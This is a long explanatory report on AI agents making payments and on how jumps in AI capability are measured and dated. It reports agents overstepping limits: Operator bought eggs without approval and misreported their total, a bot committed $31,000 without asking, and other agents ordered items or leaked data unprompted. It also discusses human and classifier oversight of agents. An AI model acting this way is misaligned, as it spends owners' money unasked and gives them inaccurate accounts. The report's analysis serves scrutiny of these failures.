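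In the Latin American pilot purchases, everyone in the payment chain could see that an agent had made the transaction. The shop trials had not established this. A shop agent with an ordinary corporate card may look like any other cardholder to the bank, which makes it harder to apply special limits to the agent or resolve a dispute later.

### Missing comparisons and uncounted failures

The shops test an agent's judgement over weeks or months, including what to stock, whom to trust and when to say no. A pilot tests whether a prepared payment route works on the day. Success in one is therefore weak evidence of success in the other. Mona's payment for its 120 eggs could have gone through Agent Pay without error, and an agent with excellent judgement could still have its card declined.

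Andon Market's finances would be easier to interpret with a similar shop for comparison. Many new gift shops lose money in their first five months, and starting with $100,000 and a three-year lease would be hard for anyone. A second shop with the same budget and a human manager would help separate the agent's mistakes from the difficulty of the trade, as would a shop run by a simple rule, such as reordering whatever sold last week.

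Without such a comparison, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. According to Luna's own post, some customers visit because an AI runs the shop, which raises sales for a while. Project Vend had the opposite problem because customers treated the shop as a game to beat. Andon Labs has announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to its agents, which get access to banking, email and a browser. If many businesses use Pion and the company publishes all the results, including closures, they could provide data that a single gift shop can't.

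The anecdotes also leave out the orders that went well. A shelf of Mona's worst purchases doesn't show whether Mona placed 50 orders or 5,000. To estimate how often a shop agent makes a money error, someone would have to classify every payment it made, as Chen and colleagues did for their simulated sellers.

For the pilots, simple arithmetic shows how little a single success can establish. If *n* independent payments all succeed, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

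highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

One successful T-shirt purchase (*n* = 1) gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate, because a system that fails 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on a single try. If eleven companies in Latin America had each made one purchase without a failure, the limit would be about 24%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 successes in a row.

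Even these limits assume that the companies counted every attempt. If a bank tried a payment six times and announced only the one that worked, readers of its press release would not know that five of the six attempts had failed.

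## What released products allow, and purchases nobody approved

AI agents sold to the public pay with their owners' cards, often in shops that no bank has prepared for agents. Most of these products require a person to approve each purchase, but they enforce this in different ways, and an agent can sometimes spend money by a route the requirement doesn't cover.

### Who has to approve what

OpenAI has changed its approach to purchases by AI several times. Operator, its first agent with its own web browser, came out in early 2025 and had to ask before buying anything. In September 2025, the company introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that they had to agree explicitly to each step. OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout, and by March 2026 had redesigned how people find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT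 Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Its always-on personal agents, Dots, followed in September. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay, came out on 13 November.

| Product | What the agent pays with | When a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (early 2025) | Cards saved in the user's shop accounts | Before each purchase, if the agent asks |
| Instant Checkout (September 2025) | A payment token | At each step |
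| ChatGPT Wallet (November 2026) | A payment token | Before each purchase, with a security check |
| Stripe's Link wallet, as launched | A one-time card or payment token | Before each purchase |
| A developer's x402 wallet | Digital currency already in the wallet | When funding it, unless the developer adds a later step |

Some products also rule out certain payments. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, ChatGPT's agent mode (the successor to Operator) has to ask before making a purchase, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers.

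### A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

Suppose an owner asks their Dot to buy running shoes. The owner has already added a Visa, Mastercard or American Express card to the wallet. When the Dot finds a pair, the owner reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*. The shop charges the token and the charge reaches the real card, but neither the shop nor the Dot sees the card number. The approval also creates a record of what the owner allowed the Dot to buy.

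The order of these steps is probably the biggest improvement on Operator, because a Dot has no token to pay with unless it asks first. Operator could access a saved card even if it hadn't asked, so it could make a purchase without approval.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. The claim depends on what counts as a security check, because Stripe's Link wallet already required the owner's approval before giving agents a one-time card or token.

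Buyers keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. A buyer who approved the wrong size would probably have a weaker case, since the record would show the approval.

OpenAI wants to loosen the requirement later. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting that users will be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent". Users would set spending limits, purchase categories or time periods, and use biometric checks to approve purchases within them in advance. OpenAI says only that this will happen "over time".

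### Payments outside the wallet

Wallet's check covers only payments made through Wallet. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots can also make purchases through any account the user connects. Online shop accounts often have a saved card, which the shop can charge without involving Wallet when a Dot places an order. OpenAI may require Dots to ask first in this case too, but that is weaker than withholding the token because it relies on the agent to ask.

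This could affect many people. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, but Wallet was at first available only in the United States on the more expensive Pro plan. Some Dot owners may therefore have connected accounts but no Wallet.

Steele cites a report that Amazon moved to block Meta's personal agent, Muse, from shopping on its site almost immediately. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) describes a man who said Muse gave his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace and sent them to his home. Neither episode establishes when Muse must ask before paying. A check on payments also doesn't protect an owner from mistakes like the one the man described, which involved no purchase.

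Software developers can let an agent make purchases without approving each one by giving it a funded x402 wallet. GPT-6 Astra paid this way in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues and made no money errors. OpenAI's consumer wallet would still require a fingerprint or similar check before the same model could buy a pair of shoes, so a product's approval requirements are poor evidence of what its model can do.

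### Shops that turn agents away

A shop can refuse an agent even when its owner has approved the purchase. OpenAI warns that websites may block agents unintentionally, and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases. Shops have spent years tuning these systems to stop automated checkouts, and now have to distinguish the bots they want from those they don't. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that OpenAI, in its guide for businesses, asks them to recognise Web Bot Auth, a way of verifying signed requests from bots.

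Other companies deliberately block AI agents. Two days before the launch of Wallet, United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets. Its policy also covers indirect access through travel agencies and aggregators, according to Steele. Constantin says Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking AI agents.

These refusals make it harder to measure how well agents perform in real shops. An agent that can't book a United flight may still be able to use the booking page, so a test needs to count blocked attempts separately from failed ones.

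### How closely people watch their agents

Approving each purchase protects owners only if they look at what they are approving. The most detailed evidence on whether people do this comes from programmers rather than shoppers.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy based on millions of interactions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and with other agents that use its models. At the time, Claude Code asked before each action by default. But The Decoder reports that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

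Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and start watching for trouble. Part of the difference may be selection, because people who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start. Watching for trouble suits programming better than payments. A programmer can often undo a bad edit after interrupting, but an x402 payment may go through before anyone can step in.

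According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, finance and accounting made up only 4.0% of agents' tool calls in the study. Across all fields, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share of calls that moved money could be higher or lower than 4.0%, because looking up an old invoice is also accounting, and a shopping agent's purchase might belong to another category.

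Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". It cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Only 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The comparison is rough, because an agent may finish five hours of human work much faster than a person. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to let an agent make payments.

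Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested whether people notice a dangerous request. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

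Anthropic tested auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than a person, reviews each action, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to just 943, or 89.6%.

The testers' poor performance may not carry over to purchases, because they had nothing of their own at stake and a price is easier to judge than a line of code. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most prompts are probably harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Plans may give them more to disagree with, though people also seem to think harder about one substantial decision than about dozens of small ones. A check on each purchase should therefore work better for someone who buys a few things a month through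 an agent than for someone whose agent asks for approval 50 times a day.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the work may have differed between the two. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default.

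An automatic reviewer for purchases would need a different design from Anthropic's classifier, which checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Every purchase sends money outside that environment, so a strict reviewer would block nearly all purchases, while a lenient one would allow orders like the 120 eggs for the Stockholm café.

A grocery order from November 2026 shows how a person can miss a mistake at the checkout. Landymore reports that the investor Matt Smith gave his agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs that weren't on it. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in the basket and couldn't explain why. It said Smith had checked out the basket himself. Wallet would also have asked him to review the items before paying, but a fingerprint can prove who approved an order without proving that they read it.

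### Counting agent payments

OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Inquisitr reports that nearly 100 million users pay for it. These figures don't measure how much agents buy, and only a small share of those users could use Wallet at launch.

Payments through x402 are easier to count because they settle on public blockchains, but the count doesn't show why someone made them. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, a single easy task added 48 payments, worth 36 cents in all, to the blockchain totals. An outsider might mistake such payments for a busy market in financial data, although the sellers were simulated.

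Someone who wants a service to look popular can inflate the numbers much further by sending money back and forth between two wallets they own. A million payments of a tenth of a cent would add up to $1,000 of apparent trade, and the owner would lose only the fees. Some of the remaining payments may come from ordinary programs that follow fixed rules, because x402 doesn't require an AI agent.

A meaningful figure would leave out known tests and transfers between wallets with the same owner, and would separate payments a person approved from those an agent made alone. It would also give the value of the payments as well as their number, since a million tiny payments can be worth less than one business flight. Anthropic's February study had a related problem, as many of the groups of actions that looked riskiest were evaluations, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

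### The eggs from Instacart

The best-documented unapproved purchase is also one of the earliest. In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to look for the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop would deliver to his home, and it made a purchase without his approval. He describes the incident in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

Fowler had logged Operator in to grocery delivery services, which gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. On one site, Operator found eggs for $5.99, but the minimum order was $20. Fowler told it he was fine with adding more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got an alert from his credit card app.

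Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and accepted a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and a 25-cent bag fee, for a total of $31.43. It then reported the total as $19.68, perhaps because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. In another of Fowler's tests, an internet plan cost $13 a month less than his own, and Operator misread the price as $13 a month.

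Fowler had given Operator the means to buy eggs but had asked it only to find them. OpenAI required Operator to get confirmation before any purchase, but this safeguard failed. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests this wasn't the only time. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. The eggs arrived, and Fowler mentions no refund.

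The task may have made the mistake more likely. Shops often show the full price with delivery only at the end of the checkout, so an agent looking for that total may have to come within one click of paying. ChatGPT Wallet would have prevented this purchase only if Fowler's card had been stored in the wallet and not at Instacart.

### A sponsorship in Davos

In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny startup in San Francisco, wanted to give a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He asked an AI bot to arrange it, and the bot began searching while he slept, according to a New York Times story that The Star reprinted as *AI agents* (2026).

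According to *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here's What That Means*, a commentary on the story by the software vendor CommBox, the bot contacted people, negotiated for Heyneman and agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship without asking him.

CommBox's text describes only an agreement for $31,000, although its headline describes the money as spent. CommBox gives no evidence that Heyneman lost that amount, and it doesn't describe a remedy. An agent can make such a promise with only access to email, without the card or bank account it would need to pay. Whether the promise binds the owner is a legal question.

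It is also unclear whether any safeguard failed. CommBox blames a lack of limits on what the bot could commit to, which would make this case different from Operator's missed confirmation. CommBox sells AI software to businesses that worry about such limits, so it stands to gain from that explanation. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, an agent platform that also appears in the New York Times story, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions. For example, a user might tell an agent to do whatever it takes to get a speaking slot but also to avoid spending money.

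Lee considers agents fully capable of ordinary shopping but says they are "fundamentally hard to trust", and his company doesn't yet recommend using them for it. A wallet that requires the user's approval before each payment would help with shopping, but it wouldn't stop an agent from promising money by email.

### A replacement swimsuit

The third case has the weakest source. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a short Ukrainian news item from October, describes a woman who had returned a swimsuit and wanted an agent to find a replacement. The agent ordered one without the usual confirmation step and paid with money from an earlier refund.

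InternetUA took the story from another Ukrainian site. It doesn't name the agent or the shop, or mention the price or any remedy, so the loss could be anything from the full price to the trouble of another return. The same article describes an agent that confused the names of two chats and posted an entrepreneur's bank statement in a company-wide Slack channel.

If the shop was holding the refund as store credit, the agent didn't need a card to spend it. Limits on a payment token wouldn't have applied, and the customer's bank would have had no transaction to alert her to. Owners who want to control an agent's spending need to account for gift cards, loyalty points and store credit as well as bank cards.

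The obvious remedy is to return the swimsuit, whoever turns out to be legally liable. One man told Fortune (2026) that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would probably complain to the Gap and expect a refund. A shop may give one to keep a loyal customer, but it is less likely to take back a dozen eggs.

### Why three cases give no rate

The Instacart purchase proves that a released agent can spend money without permission. The other two make it plausible that similar things happen with other agents, though the evidence for them is thinner. None of this establishes how often it happens. The number of cases that the public hears about depends on three quantities:

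expected reports = *N* × *p* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of tasks in which an agent could have spent money, *p* is the chance that it did so without approval, and *r* is the chance that someone publicly reported an unapproved purchase. If agents carried out a million such tasks and one unapproved purchase in 100 became public, three reports would give an estimate for *p* of 3 / (1,000,000 × 0.01), or 0.03%. With 100,000 tasks and one unapproved purchase in 1,000 becoming public, the same three reports would give an estimate of 3%, a hundred times higher.

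The chance of publicity also varies widely. Fowler was testing Operator for a newspaper column, so his $31 egg purchase was almost certain to become news. Most people would complain to the shop or do nothing. Repeated coverage can also make one incident look like several. The NZ Herald reprinted Fowler's column, the AI Incident Database recorded the incident and AARP mentioned it later, but all three were describing the same purchase. The three cases also involved different tasks over 20 months, during which the models and safeguards changed.

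Journalists are more likely to report failures, and the banks are more likely to announce agent payments that succeeded. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so averaging the two kinds of source can't be relied on to cancel them.

Companies that run agents could estimate the rate from their own records. For Wallet, OpenAI could check every charge against its record of approvals and ask a random sample of buyers whether they wanted what they approved. Purchases through connected accounts would be harder to check, because OpenAI would have to find the orders in the agents' logs and work out from each conversation whether the owner had asked for the item.

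## How a jump in capability is identified and dated

Someone could date agents' ability to pay on their own to February 2025, when Operator bought a dozen eggs without its owner's approval. Someone else could argue that agents still can't do this in December 2026, because ChatGPT Wallet requires a fingerprint or similar check for every purchase. They disagree because the first is describing what an agent has done and the second is describing what a product allows. A sudden rise in a published score can cause similar confusion, because it can come from a better model, a better harness or the way the test awards points.

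### Four dates for one ability

"When could AI do this?" may refer to any of four dates:

1. the first demonstration, when an agent did it once;
2. the first repeatable test result, when an agent did it under conditions that others could recreate;
3. the public release, when ordinary customers could get an agent with the ability;
4. permission, when the developer, the owner and anyone else with a say allowed the agent to use the ability.

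The dates needn't come in this order. Operator made an unapproved purchase although OpenAI had never permitted one. With hacking, permission has lagged behind capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the version of the model released in September 2026 refuses advanced tasks such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw, and announces plans to relax this for defenders in the following weeks. A customer who tried such a task on launch day might have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

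Test results also appear later than the abilities they measure. The evaluator METR has a model attempt each of its tasks six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and then people review any runs that look like cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that this process takes one to two weeks or more, and that METR does not test some models.

### What a pass or a fail can establish

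Suppose a model released in May falls below a test's pass mark, and the next model tested, released in August, reaches it. The ability seems to have arrived between May and August, though both limits are less certain than they appear.

The later end may be too late because companies have models before they release them. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, while ARC Prize's leaderboard dates the model to 9 July. This two-week gap hardly matters, but it could be much longer for models that no outsider has tested. Even an outsider with unusual access may be unable to share what it learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

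The earlier end of the date range is even less certain. A model can fail because of its harness, and a model that could have passed may never have taken the test. For example, ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a fail, and often the evidence shows only that an ability existed by a certain date.

### Fitting a trend

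A capability jump is a gain larger than the earlier trend predicts. METR has one of the longest trends for comparison, based on what it calls time horizons.

METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each AI agent, giving the chance *P* that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time *t*. One way to write the curve is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

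Here *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

The horizons of successive leading models have grown roughly exponentially, so their logarithms lie close to a straight line. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, a model's lead over the trend is:

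months ahead = *D* × log₂(measured horizon / predicted horizon)

If the trend predicts 6 hours and a new model reaches 12, the model is one doubling ahead. The size of that lead in months depends on which period of the trend the analyst uses. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023. The model is therefore about 6.5 months ahead by the first estimate and 4.3 months ahead by the second.

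The difference between those doubling times suggests that the trend itself changed. To test for this, an analyst can add two terms to the straight line:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀) + *d* × [*t* ≥ *t*₀]

In this equation, *t* is the model's release date and *t*₀ is the date of the suspected break. The bracket equals 1 from that date onwards and 0 before it. A positive *c* means progress became faster, and a positive *d* means there was a one-time jump. The analyst then checks whether the extra terms reduce the errors by more than chance would. An analyst who chooses *t*₀ by looking for a turn in the graph can easily be misled, since even random scatter usually seems to turn somewhere. A break is much more convincing if the analyst predicted it or if it continues to fit later models.

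Progress in 2025 seems to have sped up without any very large jumps. The forum post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, but reported no very large jumps. The pace has since increased again. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. A model can therefore be well ahead of the old trend while only keeping up with the current one.

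Horizon estimates for individual models can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers nearly 16 months of progress. The interval is wide because the model had solved most of the tasks, and too few long ones remained to show where it would start to fail. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set, and its November update used harder tasks.

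Time horizons are measured mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and none of the tasks involve payments. They are a good example of the method, but a 12-hour horizon doesn't show when agents can shop safely.

### Seven months ahead in hacking

The research group Epoch AI measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model by finding the values that together best predict the scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were tested on only some of the same benchmarks. If the best score on such an index rises by 12 points a year and a new model scores seven points above that trend, it is seven months ahead.

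The index can also show a change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR estimates the speed-up in capabilities at between 1.3 and 3 times, so it is fairly confident that there has been some acceleration but unsure how much.

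Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) used a version of the index for hacking to check Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap. This version combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

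Some people had disputed that Mythos Preview was a leap because GPT-5.5 seemed just as good. The two seemed similar partly because testers had scored an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that selected organisations received on 7 April was much stronger. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also both scored near the maximum on several older tests, so the gap became clear only with newer, harder ones.

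Epoch also had to decide what counted as the maximum score. One test requires attacks on 898 real flaws, but its developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack required. Epoch therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. Without such a correction, a model that had solved every solvable task could seem to have hit a plateau.

The evidence for a jump in *finding* flaws was weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so reports could have risen even if the model was no better at finding them. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A surge in purchases by agents would be open to the same doubt, since a company could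 have caused it by giving more people a wallet.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September

The sharpest recent jump was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of wordless games. When ARC Prize launched it on 25 March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Just over five months later, the headline score was 99.9%.

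| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best score with another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Not reported |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Not reported |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, public games only |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% to 100%, vendors' own runs |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

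The scores in the standard column come from ARC Prize. The GPT-5.5 score is from its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the next record is from its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The dates for the last three models are from its leaderboard. Press coverage of Astra followed on 3 September.

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. Many people repeated the comparison without the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did too, and argues that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

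On that basis, the gain from Sol to Astra is 54.9 points instead of 92.1, or about 60% of the headline jump. Astra's gain over Opus 5, the previous record holder, is 32.5 points with the standard harness. Even that may overstate the improvement, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test Opus 5 only at the "high" reasoning setting. Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting, 24.6 points more than Opus 5, although the two companies' "high" settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning.

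Sol and Astra can also be compared using the more helpful kind of harness. In July, OpenAI investigated why Sol had done so badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

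Astra's 99.9% is 61.6 points above 38.3%, slightly more than the gain with the standard harness. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games, but the improvement is large whichever harness is used for both. Using the same harness for both removes the part of the 92-point difference that came from switching harness between models.

There is a separate dispute over whether the standard harness is fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. The article treats this as a concession that the official test had put Sol at a disadvantage. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic's models already had features in the official test that OpenAI's lacked. If so, some of the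 gap between Sol and Opus 5 in July also came from a difference in harness.

Two vendors have since reported near-perfect scores with Opus 5. NVIDIA raised the model's score from 30% to 100% with its own harness, and Strands Agents reached 99.95% with a harness whose code is public. If neither harness contains help specific to the games, Opus 5, which anyone could use from 24 July, already had most of the ability required and lacked only ordinary software around it. The games would then be a poor example of an ability that arrived with Astra. But these are the vendors' own results, and ARC Prize's test on private games would be better evidence.

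### The size of the leap depends on the scale

With the standard harness, the record score rose four times, by 1.0, 6.3, 22.4 and 32.5 points. The last increase, Astra's, was the largest in points but the smallest in relative terms, since the new records were 3.0, 5.2, 3.9 and 2.1 times the previous ones. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims about big leaps and small steps need a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, and that AI has no such scale.

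The choice strongly affects estimates of how many months ahead of trend a result is. A straight line through the four records before Astra, in percentage points, predicts 26% for 2 September, which puts Astra's 62.7% more than six months ahead of trend. But the same line gives an impossible −4% for March.

Log-odds, ln(score / (100 − score)), suit scores between 0% and 100% better because they stretch out the differences near both ends. On this scale, the line predicts 44% for 2 September, and Astra is about three weeks ahead of it. Earlier records differed from the line by about as much, so with the standard harness, Astra mostly continued a very fast climb. ARC Prize called the model a "step-function change", but that seems to describe the whole summer's progress better than this one release.

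Mixing scores from different harnesses would give a very different answer. Against the same line, Astra's 99.9% would make the model seem seven months ahead, but its 98.6% at another reasoning setting would make it seem only 4.4 months ahead. Near the top of a scale, such small differences in score change the lead so much that the number of months is almost meaningless. Four data points are also too few for a reliable trend, and the test is too new to have more.

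Limits on a run can exaggerate a jump in the same way. OpenAI reported that Astra built working attacks for 39.0% of a set of software flaws from June to August, and Sol for 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. But the test stopped after 300 turns, and Sol reached 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits, reducing the difference to a little over threefold.

The leaderboard also shows that AI models don't all acquire an ability at the same time. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%, though ARC Prize's list doesn't identify the harness used. Grok 4.7, released in late September, scored 10%, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6%.

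### "Emergent" abilities and the 300-step task

Researchers were debating sudden gains in ability well before AI agents could make purchases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

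Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in measured capability often come from the scoring. If a multi-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden rise in the score. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared.

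The same arithmetic applies to an agent's actions, as it does to a series of licence renewals. If each of *n* steps independently succeeds with probability *p* and one mistake ruins the task, the agent finishes with probability *p*^*n*. For a task of 300 steps, such as finding a supplier, comparing offers and filling in an order over many screens:

| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Success on all 300 steps |
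|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 97% |

In a task with many steps, raising an agent's success rate on each step by less than one percentage point can take it from nearly always failing the task to usually completing it. This would look like a jump to someone who tracked only finished tasks, even if errors per step had been falling steadily for years.

A good reply to this is that users need the whole task done. For a company that delegates its purchases, the rise from 5% to 74% matters even if its cause was gradual. The two positions are compatible, because buyers can use the strict score to see when an agent became useful, while developers can use errors per step to see that this is about to happen.

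Getting that warning is harder than the formula suggests. Success rates of 99% and 99.9% per step differ by only nine errors in 1,000 steps, so a short test can miss the difference. For a similar reason, METR declines to report the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

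The steps in a task also aren't independent. Agents can notice and fix mistakes, which raises their chance of finishing, and some tasks are much harder for them than others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This kind of clustering can make the calculation very inaccurate. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its 300-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it finishes 50% of the tasks instead of the calculated 5%. Someone delegating purchases would find it more useful to know which half a task at a given shop belongs to than to know the average.

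ARC-AGI-3 has some of the features that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, because its squared score magnifies gains in efficiency and an agent that runs out of moves scores zero for the level, even if it had nearly finished.

The near-zero scores of spring 2026 did not capture the models' partial ability. ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out the rule behind it. In one game, Opus correctly saw that one action rotated a container and that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 sometimes stated the right idea and then moved on to comparing the game with Tetris or Frogger.

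Partial success could also lead an observer to date an ability too early. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. It then got stuck on the second level, which depended on the real rule. The same dating error could occur with an agent that buys correctly from one shop because the default settings happened to be right.

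### Dates for unfamiliar tools

ARC-AGI-3 gives the best range of dates for when agents became able to learn an unfamiliar interface. A partly arbitrary but sensible pass mark is 48%, OpenAI's estimate of the average human tester's score on the public games. Opus 5 scored below this in the official test on 24 July, and Sol scored below it on 29 July even with the better harness. Astra scored above it with either harness on 2 September. A released model could therefore learn such games about as well as an average person by 2 September 2026, and possibly by 24 July if the vendors' results with Opus 5 hold up.

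That date doesn't apply to all unfamiliar software. Google's Gemini Flash models had already done well with newly written programs, but only when given instructions. The best reported agent finishes fewer than half of OSWorld 2.0's long office tasks, so there is no date yet if the pass mark is finishing half of such tasks without a mistake.

### Dates for paying

The first well-documented case of an agent paying without approval is Operator's purchase of eggs in February 2025. It shows that an agent could complete a checkout, but it isn't evidence of good judgement about when to buy, because Fowler had asked only for a price.

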